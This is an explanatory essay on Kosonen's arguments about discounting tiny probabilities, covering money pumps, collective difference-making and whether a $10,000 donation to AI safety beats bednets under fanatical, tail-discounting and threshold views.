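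Some philosophers would ignore any outcome they know will not happen, whatever its probability. Kosonen gives a similar case against this view. You might know that you won't guess all seven numbers in a lottery but not know that you won't guess five. If you do guess five, you no longer know that you haven't guessed all seven, so you will want to trade a modest prize for a chance at the jackpot. But beforehand you ignore the jackpot, so you would pay to prevent the trade.

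In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) argues that discounters also violate Continuity. They would pay a fixed sum to raise their chance of a prize from just below the threshold to exactly the threshold, however small the increase. She finds this less worrying, since they at least get something for their money.

### Myopic, resolute and self-regulating agents

A discounter might reply that keeping B for free was never a real option, since you were always going to swap. Kosonen answers that only your own preferences ruled it out, and the money pump is meant to test those preferences. She then looks for ways of making decisions that would keep a discounter from being exploited.

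Myopic agents choose whatever looks best now, ignoring what they will choose later. They escape the original pump because they would refuse to pay the fee, but a seller can exploit them by reversing it. If they start with A, they will pay to exchange it for B before the first stage and, if they pass, exchange it back. They end up with A again, minus the fee. They can also end up taking the gambles that discounting was meant to rule out. Suppose the threshold is just below 1 in 100. A myopic discounter accepts a 1 in 100 chance of $10 at the risk of losing a cent. If she wins, she stakes the $10 on a 1 in 100 chance of $10,000, and then stakes that on a 1 in 100 chance of $10 million. In three steps, she has taken a one in a million gamble. Kosonen also thinks it is irrational to ignore your own future choices.

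Resolute agents make a plan and stick to it unless something unexpected happens. They can plan to keep B, refuse to pay the fee, and then decline the swap. Kosonen thinks a discounter could accept that, since it only means keeping a guaranteed good instead of gambling on a greater one. But the same strategy has terrible results when the stakes are negative.

Suppose you trim 1 per cent of the probability from each end of a lottery. The lottery gives you $1 with probability 0.98. Otherwise you can walk away with nothing or accept a coin toss that pays $1 on heads and costs you $1 million on tails. If you plan to accept the toss, you have a 99 per cent chance of $1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million. Trimming removes the loss, so the plan is worth $1. If you plan to walk away, you have a 98 per cent chance of $1, which is worth about 99 cents after trimming. Accepting is therefore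 the better plan, and a resolute agent who reaches the toss must go through with it, however large the possible loss. Kosonen writes that "no reasonable view recommends this."

Defenders of resolute choice say that the point of a plan is to make you do things that would be unreasonable on their own. Kosonen replies that this goes too far even for them. She adds that discounters who aren't resolute would still lock in the coin toss beforehand if they could, so the problem doesn't depend on anyone exploiting them. In a footnote she allows that calling this irrational might beg the question, because it may amount only to saying that the plan is bad.

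With a threshold as low as Monton's, the probability of reaching such a coin toss is at most about 1 in a quadrillion, so a resolute discounter will almost certainly never have to go through with one. This makes the problem less urgent in practice, but it is not a full defence, because principles of rationality should also hold in hypothetical cases, as Kosonen insists when she criticizes the long-run argument for maximizing. People who reject Independence for other reasons can usually avoid money pumps by being resolute, but Kosonen thinks discounters can't.

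Arif Ahmed proposed a policy called self-regulation for agents with circular preferences. Agents who follow it avoid, if possible, any step that could lead to a result they would not have chosen directly. Ahmed's version doesn't cover cases that involve chance, so Kosonen applies the idea to whole plans. Before the first stage, the only plan you would choose directly is to keep B for free. But paying the fee gets you B at a cost, and refusing leaves you with A, so neither step is acceptable and the policy gives you no guidance.

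She also considers two narrower policies. The first is never to pay for a plan that you could keep for free. This stops the original pump, but if you start with A and a seller offers B at two prices, you may choose the higher price because it comes without the later swap. The second is never to pay more for a plan than you need to. This solves that case, but a seller can get round it by changing the odds very slightly, so that the two plans are no longer identical. Kosonen also finds the second policy arbitrary, because it stops you from overpaying for B but lets you end up with A, which is even worse by the standards you started with.

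### Cibinel's dilemma

Besides money pumps, tail discounting faces an objection from Pietro Cibinel. Discounters need an exact procedure for lotteries made up entirely of improbable outcomes, and tail discounting is one. His *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any such procedure leads either to verdicts as fanatical as those of the standard theory or to circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context still leads to one or the other. If he is right, tail discounting can rank Kosonen's test cases tidily only by giving fanatical verdicts elsewhere, as it does in her example of the believer in heaven.

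### Many small chances

Discounting does have an attraction in population ethics. *Discounting small probabilities solves the intrapersonal addition paradox* (Kosonen 2021) uses it against Jacob Nebel's argument for Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Nebel first argues that a mediocre life for certain is better for a person than a tiny chance of an excellent life and otherwise never existing. He then moves from one person to many with a version of the ex ante Pareto principle, which says that if a prospect is better for everyone, it is better overall. Kosonen accepts the first step and rejects the second. Each person can ignore a negligible chance of an excellent life, but if enough people have such a chance, it can be quite likely that somebody will get one,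 and on many views that is worth more than a great many mediocre lives. Discounters have to reject the Pareto principle anyway. Suppose someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's risk from the falling bullet is small enough to ignore, although it will probably hit somebody. If each person's risk is ignored, the shot is better for everyone, so the Pareto principle implies that it is better overall, which is absurd. Giving up the principle also lets discounters resist Kowalczyk's argument about the two islands, which relies on it. But it leaves a gap between what is good for each person and what is good overall, which Kosonen considers a drawback of discounting.

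### What Kosonen defends

Kosonen ends the thesis chapter based on her 2021 paper by saying that we "must discount very small probabilities down to zero" to avoid the fate of expected utility maximizers. The thesis as a whole is more cautious. In its conclusion, she says only that discounting solves Nebel's paradox "if plausible". She holds that tail discounting and its close relative are more plausible than the other versions, but she does not claim that anyone ought to follow either rule. She also holds that discounting, if we accept it, does not undermine longtermism. She thinks the money pump for Independence greatly weakens the case for every version she has examined, and she leaves open whether any reasonable decision theory can ignore small probabilities.

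## A $10,000 gift to AI safety: what each view implies

Anyone who gives money to reduce existential risk, like someone who gives money to Pascal's mugger, accepts a very small chance of a very large benefit. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's potential. Longtermists often give priority to such risks because a catastrophe would affect everyone who might otherwise have lived in the far future. Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that ignoring tiny probabilities gives people no reason to ignore longtermism, even though a single donor is extremely unlikely to determine whether such a catastrophe happens.

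### The calculation

Kosonen takes the example of Shivani, a donor with $10,000 to give, from a 2021 paper by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2020 that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, saves a life for a little over $4,000, so Shivani could save about 2.5 lives by donating to it.

Shivani could give the $10,000 to AI safety instead. Following Greaves and MacAskill, Kosonen assumes a 0.1 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction in the next 100 years. She also assumes that $1 billion spent on AI safety would remove one hundredth of that risk. The billion would therefore lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. Shivani's gift is a hundred-thousandth of that sum, so her share of the reduction is 1 in 10 billion, or 10^-10.

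For that to be worth 2.5 lives, 25 billion future lives must be at stake. Kosonen assumes a steady population of 11 billion and an average lifespan of 80 years. That makes 137.5 million new lives a year, so it takes 182 years to reach 25 billion. She counts only people who live more than 100 years from now. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, humanity can expect 182 years beyond that point as long as its total expected lifespan is 265 years, which corresponds to an annual risk of 0.38 per cent.

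Other causes need a much longer future. For pandemics, Kosonen uses a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction this century and assumes that spending $250 billion would lower that chance by 1 per cent of its value. Astronomers have already found nearly all the largest asteroids, which leaves about a 1 in 15 billion chance that an undiscovered one will wipe us out this century. Finding the rest would cost up to $1.2 billion and lower that chance by about 5 per cent.

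| $10,000 to | Cut in the probability of catastrophe | Future lives needed to match the bednets | Expected human lifespan needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

The inputs for AI are rough and date from 2018 to 2021. The 0.1 per cent figure was deliberately cautious even then. In a survey published in 2018, the median AI expert gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from advanced AI at some point. The same experts, surveyed before any of today's leading systems existed, gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061.

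The gift's value is proportional to the risk, so a newer estimate can replace the 0.1 per cent. With a 5 per cent risk this century, the gift would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 200 million. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, that would save 40 of them in expectation. Even without counting future generations, giving to AI safety saves more lives in expectation than giving to the bednets if the risk is above about 0.3 per cent. So someone with a high estimate of AI risk may not need longtermism to justify the gift. Kosonen herself says that reducing existential risk could be the right choice even if longtermism is false.

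The assumption about what $1 billion can achieve is harder to update, because nobody can observe how much a research programme has lowered the chance of something that hasn't happened. If the money lowers the risk by only a hundredth as much as Kosonen assumes, then even with a 5 per cent risk the gift would save less than half a life in expectation among people now alive.

### Risks too small to count

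Most published estimates of existential risk are far too high for discounters to reject longtermism on the grounds that existential catastrophes are improbable enough to ignore. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Even the cautious estimate of 0.1 per cent for AI is ten times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, which is the highest threshold in the debate.

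Naive discounting could still lead you to ignore a risk of this size, because the chance that AI wipes out humanity in any particular hour is tiny. Treating equally good outcomes as the same doesn't help, since extinction tomorrow is slightly better or worse than extinction today. You could therefore ignore extinction however probable it was, which Kosonen calls absurd.

Tail discounting avoids this problem because it ignores only the best and worst outcomes. Suppose you rank outcomes from worst to best and trim a probability of 1 in 10,000 from each end. Suppose you also think there is a 1 per cent chance that the future will be worse than extinction, perhaps because it contains more suffering than happiness. Trimming the bottom removes only a hundredth of that 1 per cent. Extinction ranks above those futures, so you keep all of its probability, even if it is far less likely than 1 in 10,000.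 Kosonen thinks that futures better and worse than extinction are both likely enough to keep it out of the tails.

Under tail discounting, Shivani's gift therefore counts in full. It moves a probability of 10^-10 from extinction to survival, and neither outcome is in a tail. That shift is a million times smaller than the threshold, but tail discounting removes extreme outcomes, not small changes in the probability of outcomes outside the tails. Some discounters will see this as a defect because they wanted a rule that let them ignore long shots. They could instead compare every option with doing nothing and trim the largest gains and losses. The gift would then count for nothing, because it makes a difference only in one very unlikely case.

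### A future that may be too short

Another objection is that longtermists get their enormous estimates of the number of future people from unlikely scenarios, such as the settlement of other planets or the creation of digital minds. If we ignore those scenarios, there may be too few future people to make the gift to AI safety better than spending the money on bednets.

The case for AI safety doesn't require an enormous number of future lives. Judging by natural risks alone, humanity can expect to survive for at least 87,000 years, which means about 12 trillion lives on Earth. That is nearly 500 times as many as AI safety needs to break even, though too few for pandemic prevention or asteroid detection. At the break-even point, humanity faces an annual extinction risk of 0.38 per cent and can expect to last 265 years. The next 2,000 years account for 264 of those, so the case depends little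 on the roughly 1 in 2,000 chance that humanity lasts longer. Kosonen adds that it would be overconfident to treat space settlement and digital minds as almost impossible.

But natural risks are not the main worry, and the high estimates that answer the first objection make this objection more serious. David Thorstad points out that if the risk stays high, humanity probably won't last long, which leaves less of a future to protect. In 2003, the astronomer Martin Rees thought our civilization had no better than even odds of surviving the century. If we read that as a risk of extinction and assume it stays the same each century, humanity's expected lifespan is only about 145 years, well short of the 265 that AI safety needs.

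A simple model from Ord's book *The Precipice* shows how this works. Every century of human existence has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r.

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth exactly f × v, where v is the value of one century, however high or low the risk r is. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century, which contains about 14 billion lives on Kosonen's population figures. If the total risk is 1 in 6, Shivani's gift removes about six ten-billionths of it, which is worth about eight lives. That is about three times as good as the bednets, but the inputs could easily be wrong by more than a factor of three. With Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24 future lives, the same gift would be worth 10^14 lives.

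To get anywhere near that figure, longtermists usually have to assume that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we get through the next century or so. They call this the time of perils hypothesis, and Thorstad thinks it is probably false. According to a summary of *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he argues that leading models exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude.

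But the hypothesis matters even to people who aren't confident in it. If the risk fell to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, the gift would be worth about 14,000 lives. Someone who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of such a fall should add about 140 lives to the value of the gift, and 1 per cent is far above any threshold in this debate. Thorstad's objection greatly reduces the value of the gift for people who are almost certain that the risk will stay high, but less so for people who merely doubt that it will fall.

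### One donor among many

In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen says that the strongest of the three objections is that one donor almost certainly makes no difference. State discounting expresses this idea most naturally. In one state of the world, AI causes a catastrophe whether or not Shivani gives, and in another it causes none either way. Her gift prevents a catastrophe only in a third state, which has a probability of 10^-10. If she ignores that state, giving to AI safety achieves nothing and she should buy bednets.

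Whether she should ignore it depends on the threshold. Kosonen doesn't compare each gift with each threshold, but her figures make it easy to do so. The last row covers everyone's gifts combined.

| Gift | Chance of making the difference | Monton (5 × 10^-16) | Condorcet (7 × 10^-6) | Buffon (10^-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to asteroid detection | 3 × 10^-17 | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |
| $10,000 to pandemic prevention | 2 × 10^-14 | Count | Ignore | Ignore |
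| $10,000 to AI safety | 10^-10 | Count | Ignore | Ignore |
| $1 billion to AI safety | 10^-5 | Count | Count | Ignore |

Even five cents for AI safety would count under Monton's threshold, but a donor would have to give about $700 million to meet Condorcet's. Shivani's $10,000 would miss Condorcet's threshold however high she estimated AI risk to be, because even if catastrophe were otherwise certain, her gift would lower its probability by only 1 in 10 million. The $1 billion passes Condorcet's threshold and would also pass Buffon's if the risk were 5 per cent.

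Kosonen replies that people who ignore their own small chance of making a difference can do terribly as a group. Suppose an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and a million people each control a defence system that has a 1 in 200,000 chance of stopping it. (The numbers are only for illustration.) Using a system requires a small sacrifice. If everyone tries, the chance that at least one system works is over 99 per cent. But 1 in 200,000 is below Condorcet's threshold, so each person ignores it and doesn't make the sacrifice, and the asteroid hits.

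The usual argument for voting has the same structure. A single vote has only a tiny chance of deciding an election, but that chance is worth a lot when the result affects millions of people. Discounters can't make this argument. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to find a view that undermines mainstream longtermist projects without also undermining the case for voting or wearing a seatbelt.

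Discounters could avoid the asteroid disaster by considering what everyone in the same position can achieve together, a principle Kosonen calls collective difference-making. But then Shivani should consider what all the donors to AI safety can achieve together, and Kosonen thinks their combined chance is large enough to count. So discounting doesn't undermine longtermism if the principle is right, and we have little reason to accept discounting if the principle is wrong, because it then leads to disasters like the asteroid case. However, $1 billion is still not enough with Buffon's threshold and a 0.1 per cent risk, so whether the donors' combined chance counts depends on the threshold, the risk and how much money we include.

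Collective difference-making doesn't force you to pay Pascal's mugger. Even if he makes his offer to a vast number of people, their chances of success don't accumulate, because either he has magical powers or he doesn't. Wilkinson uses a similar idea to answer Monton's point that one life is too short for long shots to succeed. He says that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and that with enough repetition "even fanatical choices will pay off eventually." Kosonen points out that this is true only if the chances are sufficiently independent.

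Gifts to AI safety fall between the two cases. All the donors face the same possible catastrophe, and if the risk is 0.1 per cent, even complete success would make a difference only one time in a thousand. But more money can bring their combined chance of making a difference closer to that limit, whereas paying the mugger more doesn't make him any more likely to have magical powers.

A drawback of the principle is that it violates separability. Whether you should use your defence system depends on how many other people have one, even if they live in another galaxy. Leaving distant people out creates another problem. Kosonen imagines many planets, each with its own asteroid and a single defence system that is very unlikely to work. If the people on each planet consider only their own chances, nobody tries and every planet is lost, although some would probably have survived if they had all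 tried. But if everyone everywhere counts, the combined chance may nearly always be above the threshold, and discounters would hardly ever discount anything.

A consequentialist might also ask why the combined chance should matter at all. Shivani can decide only where her own $10,000 goes, and none of her options has the effect of a billion dollars. Kosonen mentions several possible answers. Perhaps groups have reasons to act that apply to their members, or perhaps we should follow the rules that would have the best results if people accepted them. Another answer comes from evidential decision theory, which tells you to choose the act that would be the best news about what will happen. On this theory, if Shivani's gift is good evidence that similar people will also give, she should take their gifts into account. Consequentialists who judge each act by what it causes will not accept any of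 these answers.

But they have a simpler reason to reject the third objection. If what matters is how well the world goes, Shivani should compare how likely each possible future is with her gift and without it. It is not obvious why she should single out the futures where she makes the difference. Tail discounting compares whole futures in this way, and it counts her 10^-10 in full. So the objection is strongest for people who care specifically about whether they make a difference, which a consequentialist has no special reason to do.

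### What the other views imply

Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism is not about AI safety, so we have to infer its consequences for Shivani. He clearly wouldn't object that her chance is too small. But fanaticism alone doesn't imply that she should give to AI safety, because it implies only that some prize is large enough to justify a 1 in 10 billion chance, not how large that prize must be. Wilkinson thinks we might as well accept expected value theory too, which would put the threshold at 25 billion lives.

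His view may also imply that she should fund research into computers made of positronium instead of AI safety. Positronium is a form of matter that will be common in the far future and might support infinitely many blissful lives. In his malaria example, he ranks this research above the malaria charity even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. If AI safety could save only a finite number of lives, the research would rank above it too. But people have to survive to build such computers, so AI safety might raise the chance of infinitely many lives by more than the research would.

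Beckstead and Thomas discuss this kind of reasoning without mentioning AI. They leave their paradox unresolved, so they have no verdict on Shivani's gift. If she is a fanatic, the chance of an infinite payoff will probably decide her choice. This would change her reasons but might not change much in practice, since whatever helps our descendants survive and flourish is probably also the best way to reach infinite value, if anyone can reach it. In their example, the main reason to prevent climate change would be that someone might then find a way to create infinite value, and the harm to future generations would be secondary. By the same reasoning, the main purpose of AI safety would be to keep that possibility open. Beckstead and Thomas also worry that we often can't tell how our choices affect the chance of infinite value, which could leave Shivani with no idea what to do.

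If she rejects fanaticism by putting an upper limit on value, the result depends on the limit. Suppose saving a first life is worth one unit and the whole future can never be worth more than 25 billion. Then a 10^-10 chance of securing that future can't be better than saving 2.5 lives for certain. With a much higher limit, giving to AI safety could still be better.

Monton's proposal in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* doesn't rule out the AI safety gift at his own threshold, although it is the view people would most naturally expect to do so. A 1 in 10 billion chance is 200,000 times the threshold below which he treats events as impossible. If he maximizes expected utility over the remaining outcomes, he should prefer AI safety to bednets whenever the expected future is long enough. Only the asteroid gift falls below his threshold, and even that may depend on how Shivani gives.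 Kosonen reports that Monton would have us consider similar choices by the same person together. Twenty gifts of $10,000 to asteroid detection have a combined chance just above his threshold, so a donor who plans to give every year for twenty years might have to count them all, while twenty donors who each give once could ignore theirs.
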